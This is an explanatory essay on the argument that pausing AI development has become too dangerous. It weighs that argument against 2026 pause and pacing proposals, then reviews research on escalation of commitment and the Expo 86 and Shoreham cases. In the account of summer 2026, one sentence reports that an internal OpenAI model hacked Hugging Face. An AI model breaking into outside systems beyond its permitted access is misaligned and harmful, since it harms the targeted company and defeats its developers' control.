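# Escalation of commitment and the argument that pausing AI has become too dangerous

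## The argument that it is too late to pause AI

A pause in AI development would halt the training of more capable AI models, either for a set time or until developers meet some condition. Some people argue that it is too late for a pause. They accept that the technology is dangerous and allow that a halt might have been reasonable earlier, but they say that events since then have made a halt more dangerous than carrying on.

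A recent example is *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted under a pseudonym on 30 November 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. The post accepts that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) carries an existential risk, but opposes a pause. Wolajacy argues that AI progress is driven in the long run by Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, and in the short run by investment, which depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. Investors who stopped would be hard to bring back, in wolajacy's view, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long stretch of scarce money and slow progress. Wolajacy regards never developing superintelligence as worse than a moderate existential risk, and therefore considers a pause the worse gamble.

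Managers of failing projects make a similar argument. They admit that the project is late and over budget, and that perhaps the board should have cancelled it at the planning stage, but they say that the firm has now signed the contracts and switched off the old system, so stopping would cost more than finishing. Sometimes they are right, but psychologists and management researchers have documented many cases in which they were wrong. These researchers call continued investment after bad news "escalation of commitment".

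The argument only partly resembles escalation of commitment. The bad news about AI concerns its dangers, while the models keep improving and selling. The person making the argument may also have invested nothing in AI. An anonymous forum user, for example, has less to defend than an executive who has raised billions for data centres.

### The argument in standard form

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

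1. Stopping was once acceptable.
2. Something has changed since.
3. Because of that change, stopping now would do more expected harm than going on.
4. No available form of stopping avoids that harm.

The conclusion is that developers should continue. "Expected harm" means the sum of possible harms, each weighted by its probability. Let *D(s, t)* be the expected harm of a form of stopping *s* at time *t*, minus the expected harm of continuing. Premise 1 is then that *D* was zero or below at some past date for at least one available form of stopping. Premises 3 and 4 together imply that *D* is above zero today for every form still available. Premise 2 gives the cause of *D*'s rise above zero.

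Because *D* is a difference, premise 3 requires an estimate of the harm from continuing as well as the harm from pausing. The more dangerous a speaker thinks AI is, the larger the harm from pausing has to be for the premise to hold. Wolajacy's conclusion depends on how likely a pause is to become permanent. Earlier the same month, the AI researcher Katja Grace had argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that development was unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people would hardly forget about a technology with so much to offer. Grace's position is the stronger one, at least as far as investment goes. If Moore's law continues through an AI winter, as wolajacy's own account allows, the price of any given training run keeps falling, and investors need less money to start again. A loss of investment could therefore cause a long delay, but it gives much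 less reason to expect that superintelligence would never arrive, which is the outcome wolajacy considered worse than a moderate existential risk.

Many objections to a pause do not depend on premise 2. When the first large call for one appeared in March 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted a critic who thought that governments pausing technologies they did not understand would be anti-competitive and "awful innovation policy". In the same report, the linguist Emily Bender rejected the idea that the risks had ever come from AI being too powerful. Both are arguments that a pause was always a bad idea, so if either is sound, it was already sound in 2023 and later events do not affect it.

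It can be hard to tell at first whether an argument against pausing is a "too late" argument. The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argued that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies. Trailing companies could have caught up in 2023 too, so this becomes a "too late" argument only with a further claim, such as that the followers are now closer behind. Thiessen (2026), in the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, came closer to identifying such a change, quoting Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that "we cannot slow down". The reason given is that better AI now helps to build better AI, so a country that loses its lead may never regain it.

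A speaker's earlier statements are therefore relevant. Someone who called a pause premature in 2023 and calls it too late in 2026 has never named a date when stopping would have been right, so their argument lacks premise 1.

Supporters of a pause also say "too late", but for a different purpose. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warned that unless companies and governments lay the groundwork for slowing down in advance, "it will be too late" to coordinate well. The warning is a forecast that a useful option, stopping together, will disappear. If it does, opponents of a pause could cite the loss in premise 2, but the loss would not make stopping harmful.

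### Impossible and dangerous

"A pause is impossible" and "a pause is dangerous" are separate claims that people often run together. Calling a pause impossible means that no form of stopping is available, while calling it dangerous assumes that one is available and puts *D* above zero. In September 2026, CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* reported one expert's view that a slowdown across companies and countries could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Governments did sign those treaties, so the comparison is about difficulty, and it leaves open whether a slowdown would do any harm once the parties had agreed to it.

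Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). To show that a pause is infeasible, he would need evidence about what governments would agree to and could verify, and to show that it is undesirable, he would need evidence about what would happen if they did agree. His stated reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. He presents this as a view he still holds, so his position is closer to saying that a pause was always a bad idea than to saying that it is now too late for one.

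Confusing the two claims is a particular problem at premise 4. If there is no available way to stop, it is trivially true that no available way avoids the harm, so a speaker can seem to have established the premise without having shown any harm. The distinction also affects what people should do. Someone who thinks a worldwide pause is impossible but not dangerous should be glad if diplomats deliver one, and might even help them, while someone who thinks it is dangerous should turn it down.

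The one honest way to get from the first claim to the second is to argue that an attempt at a worldwide pause might fail halfway, stopping the more careful developers while the others carry on. The danger then comes from the partial pause, and anyone who makes this argument has to say how likely that outcome is.

### Who would stop

The harm a pause would do depends heavily on who takes part. The proposed pauses are by one company, by one country or by all developers.

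The bluntest version of a one-company pause is called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". In Decker's description, AI companies would stop at once whether or not anyone joined them, and employees who care about safety would resign. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is the wrong version to argue about. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) described a company that halts its frontier training runs (those for the most capable models), defines the halt in terms of its own teams and projects, and moves its staff to product work and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training, so the length of its wait limits how far it can fall behind competitors. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause only if others do would be easier to get from a company,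 because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

A pause by one country raises the same worry about competition, but between states, which in the current debate are nearly always the United States and China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, proposes such a pause as a first step. AI research and development would pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to signal seriousness to China, and negotiators would then try very hard for an international deal. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

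The best-known proposal for a pause by all developers is the open letter of March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to enforce. The signatories wanted work on making existing systems safer and more reliable to continue, and did not ask for a halt to AI development in general.

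An objection to one kind of pause often fails against another. The trailing companies in Decker's argument cannot catch up if the pause binds them too, and Brose's fear of losing the lead to China has little force if China also stops. wolajacy's argument, by contrast, applies to a halt by every developer at once, which would put momentum at risk. If only one company stops, investors can move their money to its competitors and the momentum survives. Premise 4 covers every available form of stopping, so a defender of the full argument needs a case against each one.

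### Pausing and pacing

Amodei rejects a pause and favours pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, takes a similar position. He said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

Lifland's estimates suggest that pacing AI development can delay it more than halting one part of it, depending on the details. Amodei proposes, as one pacing rule, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group modelled this rule on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In the model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar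 work by about three and a half to five months. Postponing a single large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The ranges around these medians are wide, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is somewhat too low.

If a pause is dangerous because rivals would overtake, as the "too late" argument holds, then pacing by the same actors also gives up some ground. Brose is consistent, since he opposes slowing down at all. Anyone who opposes a pause but supports pacing has to explain roughly where between the two the harm becomes unacceptable, and why.

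### The debate from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. The technology news site The Decoder later judged that the letter had not affected the industry's pace. On the letter's first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute (2024) complained that even companies which took safety seriously planned to experiment until their experiments became clearly dangerous, and only then to consider a pause. In 2025 the institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who backed the statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium in the usual sense.

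The question returned in 2026 because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. On 4 June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) answered that three years had passed since the first letter and humans were still around. That is an objection to the claim that AI is dangerous and doesn't address whether it is too late to pause. That summer, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter asking for the ability to pace development, and news came out that an internal OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

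In September Amodei published a plan for slowing down. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 12 September that Altman and Musk supported it. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. By November the dispute had shifted to whether a single company should stop alone, and in late November Amodei's second essay proposed legislation to control the pace of frontier AI development. No pause by all developers had taken place by early December 2026.

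### Sunk costs and two explanations

AI companies spent enormous sums between the first letter and the latest essays. Judging whether that spending is a reason to continue requires the idea of a sunk cost, which is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered.

Suppose a driver pays $900 for a new gearbox, and a month later the engine fails. Repairing the engine would cost $2,000, and an equally good second-hand car would cost $1,600. The driver should buy the other car. Repairing the old one to avoid wasting the $900 would be counting a sunk cost, since the $900 is gone either way. But if the new gearbox means the repaired car would outlast the replacement by several years, that future benefit belongs in the comparison. Similarly, the money a company spent on a data centre is no reason to keep training models in it, but the data centre still exists, and what people would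 do with its computing power during and after a pause affects whether the pause is wise.

Path dependence and escalation bias are rival explanations of why someone would say that it is too late to stop. If the explanation is path dependence, earlier events have changed which options remain or which of them is best, and the speaker is describing a real constraint. Escalation bias is the tendency to persist with a commitment further than the future costs and benefits justify, in which case the speaker is rationalising what they were going to do anyway.

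The claim that pausing has become too dangerous can reflect both path dependence and bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing carries an expected harm of 8, and that the expected harm of pausing has risen from 2 to 6 because rivals have caught up. A developer committed to continuing estimates the harm of pausing at 12. The rise from 2 to 6 is path dependence, and the developer's overestimate of 6 is bias. The bias changes the decision, because an accurate estimate would still favour pausing. If the true harm of pausing had risen to 9, the developer would still be overestimating it, by 3, but would be right to continue.

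## Escalation of commitment in experiments

Psychologists study escalation of commitment by giving people a failing project and asking what they would do next. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) defines such a situation by three conditions: the person has sunk costs, has received negative feedback (news that the project is doing worse than expected), and can choose between persisting and withdrawing. Anyone who then continues, or invests more, is escalating their commitment.

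People often persist without meeting these conditions. A firm in the fourth year of a six-year project has sunk costs, but if the project is on schedule, the firm has had no bad news. A tenant who dislikes a flat but cannot end the lease before December is not choosing to stay. The choice condition matters for AI because people who think a pause is impossible are denying that developers have a choice. If they are right, developers who carry on are not escalating.

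Some researchers define escalation as irrational. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026), for example, describes it as continued investment "despite clear signals that termination would be more rational". But continuing after bad news can be the right decision, for instance when little of the cost remains, so continuing does not by itself prove escalation bias. Experimenters try to isolate the bias by giving two groups the same prospects but different pasts. If the groups then decide differently, their pasts must have influenced them.

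### Staw's experiment

In 1976, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published the experiment that started the field, under the title *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. In it, 240 business undergraduates at the University of Illinois each played an executive at a company with falling income, which had development money to spend on either consumer or industrial products.

Half the students chose which of the two divisions would receive the first $10 million, and wrote a short justification. The other half read that another person had already chosen. Every student then saw five years of results. In half the cases the chosen division had become profitable while the other kept losing money, and in the other half the reverse had happened. Finally, the students divided a further $20 million between the divisions as they liked, and Staw measured how much went to the division that had received the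 first investment. The averages, to the nearest half million dollars, were:

| | Chosen division did badly | Chosen division did well |
|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | $13 million | $9 million |
| Another person made the first choice | $9.5 million | $8.5 million |

Bad results raised the allocation by about $4 million among students who had made the first choice themselves, but by only about $1 million among the others. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people put more money into their own failing choice because withdrawing would mean admitting they had been wrong.

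The evidence for bias is the gap between students who had made the first choice and students who had not, since a division's prospects do not depend on who chose it. The experiment does not show what the right allocation was. The students could not know how much an extra dollar would earn in each division, and someone who thought a weak division needed more help could reasonably have given it $13 million.

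That gap may also have arisen because the students who made the first choice still believed in their division. They presumably picked the one they thought better, whereas many of the others inherited a choice they would not have made. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists a preference for the initial decision as a cause of escalation separate from personal responsibility.

### Attempts to repeat the result

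Other researchers have had mixed results with Staw's design. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, ran only the condition in which people had made a choice and seen it fail, and observed no escalation. Some participants cut the funds of the division they had chosen, and others split the money about equally. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation bias*, tested 365 people on advertising and product-design decisions and found little evidence of the bias in seven comparisons. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reported that responsibility and bad outcomes both contributed to escalation among 257 undergraduates, but that neither was necessary.

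The clearest failure to replicate came from Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. They translated Staw's materials into Polish and recruited 425 people, then excluded those who finished the survey implausibly quickly or slowly, which left 365. That sample gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.26. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

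Białek and colleagues found no effect of responsibility, either alone or in combination with bad results. The *p*-value for the combination was 0.70, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they report an effect. Skill with numbers and a habit of reflective thinking did not predict escalation either. Participants gave more money to the chosen division when it had done well. Białek and colleagues describe this as consistent with Staw's result, but Staw's students gave the chosen division more when it had done badly.

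Unlike Staw's participants, the Polish participants did not write a justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues left out this step because they thought it would also improve people's memory of the case, making the two effects hard to separate. If self-justification drives escalation, writing down one's reasons could well strengthen it, so the missing step might explain part of the null result. It is harder to see why omitting it would reverse the response to bad news.

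Two later replications were less negative. In an online atlas of replications, FORRT's record for *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists the outcome of a study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) as mixed. The first of their two experiments found no evidence that the effect lasts over time. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (June 2025) reported partial support for Staw. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data.

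Responsibility for a bad decision probably raises commitment in some settings, but nobody has established which ones. The gap Staw found in 1976 is a poor guide to the effect's usual size.

### Why people persist

Schultze and colleagues (2012) looked for signs of self-justification in how people handle information. People who were responsible for a failing decision searched for information in much the same way as people who were not, and did not seek out material that supported their choice. However, their evaluation of what they found was biased towards reinvesting, and this bias explained part of their extra commitment. "Too late" arguments depend on judgements of this kind. An executive may read both reassuring and alarming reports on the risks of a pause and still give too much weight to the alarming ones.

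Responsibility may also be a proxy for another cause of escalation. *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* (Lee et al., 2024) compared goals people set for themselves with goals they received from others. According to a summary by Nickel and colleagues, escalation was highest for self-set goals and lowest for inherited ones, and responsibility did not explain the difference.

A simpler explanation is that people dislike waste. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) asked participants to imagine that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another, and then discovered that both fell on the same weekend. The participants expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more, but about half chose the expensive one. Self-justification doesn't explain this result well, because no project was failing and the same person had bought both trips. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated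 three studies from a 1996 paper by Arkes on waste, and two replicated. In one of the two, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice.

Arkes and Blumer also wrote the best-known scenario in the field. An aircraft company has spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar cannot detect. A competitor then starts selling a better one. About 85 per cent of participants would have spent the last million. In a version where the company had spent nothing, only about 17 per cent would have put a million into the same idea.

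The plane in the first version was also 90 per cent finished, so sunk costs may not explain the difference. Howard Garland and Donald Conlon (1998) argued that researchers had often confused sunk costs with nearness to completion. In their experiments, nearness to completion predicted people's willingness to continue better than the amount already spent. Unlike past spending, it can be a good reason to carry on, because the last million buys a finished plane rather than only the start of one.

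People also take more risks to escape a loss. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has a larger expected loss, at 3,200, but 92 per cent of people took it. Under prospect theory, their account of such choices, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. A manager who measures losses from the start of the project already has a large one, so another failure would hurt little, while success would erase the loss.

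A worked example shows how this could produce escalation. Suppose a company has lost $9 million on a project, and another $1 million would buy a probability *p* of earning $10 million. In prospect theory a gain of *x* has a value of about *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* has a value of about −2.25 × *x*^0.88, using estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. (The example leaves out the way people distort probabilities.) A manager who counts from the start of the project compares a certain loss of 9 with a chance 1 − *p* of losing 10. The manager continues if

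(1 − *p*) × 10^0.88 < 9^0.88,

which holds when *p* is above about 9 per cent. A newcomer who counts from today sees a possible gain of 9 and a possible loss of 1, and continues if

*p* × 9^0.88 > (1 − *p*) × 2.25,

which holds only when *p* is above about 25 per cent. The manager is therefore far readier to continue than the newcomer. But someone who simply compared the expected earnings with the cost would continue at anything above 10 per cent, so the manager is nearly right and the newcomer is much too cautious. An experiment that finds a difference between people with and without sunk costs shows that the past influenced somebody. It does not show which group made the mistake.

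Expected regret can lead people either to persist or to withdraw. Nickel and colleagues summarise four experiments by Wong and Kwong (2007), with 623 participants, in which people escalated more when they expected to regret withdrawing and less when they expected to regret persisting. In experiments by Sarangee and colleagues (2013), repeated bad news increased the regret people expected from continuing a project, but did not change the regret they expected from dropping it. That would help to explain why people eventually quit and why they take so long to do so.

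Feldman and Wong proposed a different explanation, that bad news makes people want to act. Their participants played a vice-president who had started a $10 million project, spent half the money, and then learned that a rival firm was selling a better product. In one version, the project would close unless the vice-president authorised more money. In the other, the company had approved the whole budget in advance, and the project would continue unless the vice-president stopped it.

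Participants were more willing to continue when continuing required action. In the first experiment, with 82 students in Hong Kong, their willingness averaged 57 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 40 when stopping required action. The effect was weaker in some of the later experiments, and across all four it was *d* = 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). Staw's students had to allocate money to the failing division, so some of their apparent self-justification may have been a wish to act. The result also counts against the idea that people continue only out of inertia. On this evidence, a board that must approve each new training run would be more likely to keep going after bad news than a board that must intervene to stop one.

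### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines many studies, so it depends less on any one experiment. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined about 100 effect sizes from research between 1976 and 2013. The average effect of sunk costs was *d* = 0.50 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63). They calculated that it would take 148 further studies with null results to bring the average down to 0.2.

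Roth and colleagues found an average effect of 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a ski trip, and 0.44 for decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project, which are closer to the AI case. An effect of 0.44 means that a random person from the group with high sunk costs would be more willing to continue than a random person from the group with low or no sunk costs about 62 per cent of the time.

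The effects varied widely around the average. For unfinished projects, the underlying effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.8, nearly twice their mean, even after the analysis allowed for differences between the studies. If the effects are normally distributed, sunk costs would make people less willing to continue in roughly three out of ten settings.

Some factors that one would expect to matter turned out to be weak. Familiarity with economics did not significantly reduce the effect for either kind of decision. Participants outside universities showed a somewhat smaller effect than students when deciding about unfinished projects, but the difference was not statistically significant. Studies that did not control for confounding factors reported smaller effects, which counts against the view that nearness to completion explains most of the sunk-cost effect, though the evidence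 for this difference was weak (*p* = 0.098).

Time had opposite effects on the two kinds of decision. People felt less pressure to use a ticket or a holiday the longer ago they had paid for it. With unfinished projects, the sunk-cost effect was stronger when a long time had passed between the first decision and the later one. Roth and colleagues suggest that people treat the elapsed time as a further investment. If so, the sunk-cost effect would grow over a programme that runs for years.

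*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the determinants of escalation in general, not only sunk costs. According to the summary in *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, the review covered more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that having already spent money and time is associated with more escalation. Past spending is thus a better-supported cause of escalation than personal responsibility, the cause Staw originally proposed.

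### How an earlier mistake changes the next decision

Most of these experiments give people a single project, with none before it. Managers, however, remember earlier projects, including ones they should have stopped and ones they should have kept. Nickel and colleagues tested how such memories affect the next decision among managers who had recently developed new products.

In the first study, 126 managers played the head of innovation at a firm that makes car sensors. On their recommendation, the firm had spent €15.68 million on an airbag sensor, and they now had to advise whether to spend another €3 million to launch it. The forecasts missed every target top management had set. Expected profit, for example, was €250,000 a year against a target of €500,000.

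Before deciding, the managers read about an earlier project, a brake sensor. Half read that they had supported its launch and that it had failed. The others read that they had advised against the launch and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product. Managers who had wrongly advised against the launch were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale (*p* = 0.036), a fairly small effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Overall, 47 per cent of the managers recommended continuing.

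In the second study, 176 managers made the earlier mistake themselves. They decided whether to continue or sell a project to develop self-repairing concrete, then learned that their decision had been wrong, whichever it was. They then reconsidered an adhesive project that they had approved earlier. Its expected value had fallen to $1.17 million, and another company was offering $1.8 million for the technology. Selling was the better choice, but 64 per cent recommended continuing. Managers who had wrongly sold the concrete project were again more inclined to continue than those who had wrongly kept it, by 0.7 points (*p* = 0.041).

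Because the managers chose whether to quit or persist, the two groups may have differed from the start. But people inclined to quit would presumably have quit the adhesive project as well, so this difference should have hidden the effect rather than created it. A more serious limitation is that neither study included managers who had made no earlier mistake. Quitting too early may have made people persist more, or persisting too long may have made them persist less, and the results cannot separate the two. An earlier experiment by Ku (2008) supports the second possibility, since people who regretted escalating the first time escalated less the next time.

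The evidence on why this happens is weaker. Nickel and colleagues expected the type of earlier mistake to affect which kind of regret managers anticipated, and that regret to affect their decision. Across the whole sample, the type of mistake did not significantly affect either kind of regret. The predicted pattern appeared only in managers who cared little about security and duty, or who cared a great deal about gains and ideals, and the result for the latter group was only just significant (*p* = 0.047).

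If the main finding holds outside the experiment, executives who once held back a product and watched a competitor succeed would find it harder to pause the next time. They would also have learned something real about their competitors, and the experiment cannot show how much of their reluctance this would justify.

### From student role-play to boards and governments

Students playing executives lose nothing if they choose badly. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no experiments on responsibility have had real consequences for the participants. Some experiments on sunk costs have, and their results differ. In a computer treasure hunt by Friedman and colleagues (2007), most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) gave the same people hypothetical scenarios and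 a task in which they had to act, and found the usual sunk-cost effect in the scenarios but the opposite in the task.

*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) did find a sunk-cost effect when participants invested real effort. They worked to earn a lottery and were then offered a better one in exchange, but 23 per cent kept the worse lottery. About a third of that effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own. The effect may also depend on what people invest, since Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that several direct replications failed to confirm an earlier sunk-cost effect for mental effort.

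Professional experience offers some protection against escalation, but not reliably. Roth and colleagues describe one study in which people who knew the field showed no sunk-cost effect, and another in which accountants and business students decided better than psychology students. They found only three samples of non-students with economic training deciding about unfinished projects, too few to settle the matter. The innovation managers studied by Nickel and colleagues did not always cut their losses, though they too were playing a role.

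Boards also decide as groups. Huang and colleagues (2019) followed 66 teams through a business simulation and found that shared hope increased escalation more than shared fear reduced it. Bragger and colleagues (2003) found that past success delayed people's exit from failing ventures, especially when the feedback was ambiguous. Both results seem relevant to AI companies, whose products sell well while the evidence about the products' dangers remains in dispute.

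Evidence that responsibility affects escalation inside real organisations is limited. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested whether people in a working organisation escalate less when someone else made the first decision, and found only conditional support.

Government ministers often inherit projects from their predecessors. If Staw was right about responsibility, a new minister should find it easier to stop such a project. But people can also persist because of what others have invested. In a study by Christopher Olivola (2018), participants were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. Ministers also face pressures that the experiments leave out, such as the effect of a reversal on the government's reputation.

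The influence of past spending, or the sunk-cost effect, is the finding most likely to apply to boards and governments, because it has appeared in many studies, some with real stakes. Four experiments support action framing, but the same two researchers ran all of them and used hypothetical scenarios. Personal responsibility is the most famous of the three findings but is less dependable. The experiments justify suspicion of a board that wants to continue a failing project, but even the sunk-cost effect varies too much between settings to determine how far to discount the board's estimates.

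## How organisations keep failing projects going

An organisation can continue a failing project even if none of its managers is biased, because contractors, politicians and lenders may all have reasons to want it finished. Experiments on individuals leave out most of these pressures, so in the 1980s Barry Staw and Jerry Ross began to study escalation in the history of real projects.

In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues summarise the four groups of causes that Staw and Ross arrived at. Project causes are objective features of the investment, such as the size of the payoff. Psychological causes, including self-justification, lead people to misread information about the investment. Social causes include the wish to save face and admiration for leaders who persevere. Structural causes are political or competitive pressures that tie the organisation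 to its course.

Ross and Staw argued that these causes matter at different times. A project starts because it looks worthwhile. When bad news comes, the people who started the project play it down and defend the project in public, which gives them more to lose by withdrawing. By the time they might admit a mistake, suppliers, voters or other parts of the organisation depend on the project, and stopping would itself do damage.

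If this is right, a claim that it is too late to stop can be false in a project's middle years and become true near its end. The people who make the claim may also have helped make it true by persisting earlier for poor reasons.

### Expo 86

*Expo 86* (Ross and Staw, 1986) describes how the provincial government of British Columbia stuck to its plans for the 1986 world's fair in Vancouver as the financial forecasts worsened. The projected loss rose from $6 million in 1978 to more than $300 million by 1985, and the projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion.

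William Bennett, the province's premier, proposed the fair to bring attention and money to the province, which was in recession. As the forecasts worsened, he argued hard for continuing and staked his career on the fair, so he might have lost office if he had withdrawn. By the last stage, interest groups were pressing for the fair, stopping had become expensive, and broader goals for the region had become more important. Ross and Staw attributed the persistence in the middle stage to psychological and social commitment, and in the last stage to structural causes.

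Radzicki and colleagues interviewed Bennett and reached a different explanation. He told them that from the beginning the planners had wanted international attention, more tourism, trade with countries around the Pacific, and a developed site with lasting infrastructure. On this account, the operating loss was the price of those benefits, and critics who looked only at the loss were ignoring what the province got in return.

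Ross and Staw say the broader regional goals appeared in the last stage, while Bennett says they were there from the start. Planning documents from the late 1970s could settle this better than an interview with the politician who had most to defend. Even if Bennett was right about the timing, he would still need to show that tourism and trade were worth a loss of $300 million, when the first forecast was $6 million.

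Radzicki and colleagues also built a computer model of a manager who keeps updating the expected costs and benefits of a project. The manager becomes more willing to reinvest when the expected benefits or the expected cost of stopping rise, and less willing when the expected costs of the project rise. The manager in the model sometimes continued with what an observer would call a failing project, without making any error of reasoning. A budget history like Expo's is therefore not enough to prove bias, although the model cannot show that Bennett reasoned this way. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) later drew attention to switching costs, which an organisation incurs only if it stops. For a fair about to open, these would probably have included compensation for contractors.

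### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced in April 1966 that it would build a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York. The first cost estimate was about $65 million according to the broadcaster News 12, or $75 million according to Ross and Staw's *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993). The cost rose to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled in that time, so inflation explains only a small part of the increase. LILCO finished the plant but never sold any power from it.

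The original case for Shoreham was that it could supply nearly half a million homes, using a technology that many people regarded as the future. Opposition grew after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and in 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate the area safely. All but one of the county's 18 legislators came to oppose the plant. The South Shore Press' *Cautionary Tale of Long Island's Last Big Power Project* reports that the exception, Lou Howard, argued that a growing population needed a large power plant. He also disliked the thought of throwing away the hundreds of millions already invested, which were a sunk cost.

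LILCO caused some of its own trouble. A state court's opinion on the legal database vLex lists poor scheduling, an unreasonable number of design changes, low productivity and weak supervision of the purchase of diesel generators. In June 1985 LILCO received a $1.35 billion penalty, which its shareholders had to bear, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry*.

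By then people were also arguing about whether the alternatives were cheaper. One group wanted to replace Shoreham with energy conservation and power from Canada and upstate New York, which it estimated would cost about the same as the plant. If the group was counting the plant's whole cost, most of which LILCO had already spent, finishing Shoreham was much cheaper than replacing it.

In the final years, LILCO was already in financial difficulty. Regulators usually let a utility charge customers for a plant once it is in service, so closing Shoreham without compensation could have ruined the company. In May 1988 LILCO agreed to sell the $5.3 billion plant to the state for $1, as the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reported. In return, it could raise its rates by 5 per cent in each of the next three years, or nearly 16 per cent in total, and would remain a private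 company despite the state's earlier threat to take it over. A settlement in February 1989 provided for a public authority to acquire and close the plant, and the courts upheld it, according to a ruling published by the legal site Leagle.

Abandoning the plant was expensive. The 1988 agreement put the cost of decommissioning at more than $400 million, but LILCO eventually reported decommissioning, closure and property costs of $965 million, according to the Office of the New York State Comptroller. Some of this would have been spent anyway, because every nuclear plant eventually has to be decommissioned. The rate increases moved money from customers to LILCO, which made abandoning the plant easier for the company but no cheaper for Long Island as a whole.

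Shoreham received its full-power operating licence on 21 April 1989, after its owner, LILCO, had agreed to give it up. The billions already spent were no reason to open or close the plant. The decision depended on whether the electricity from the finished plant was worth the running costs and the risk of an accident in a place that the county thought it could not evacuate. It is quite possible that LILCO should have stopped building in the 1970s and that, by 1989, the better choice was to run the plant.

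### When the reasons change

Over the years, supporters of Expo and Shoreham gave different reasons for the same conclusion. This looks like rationalisation, but the circumstances had changed too. Someone who compared Shoreham with imported power in 1985 was answering a question that hardly arose in 1966. The reasons also came from different people. Howard, for example, was a county legislator and did not speak for LILCO.

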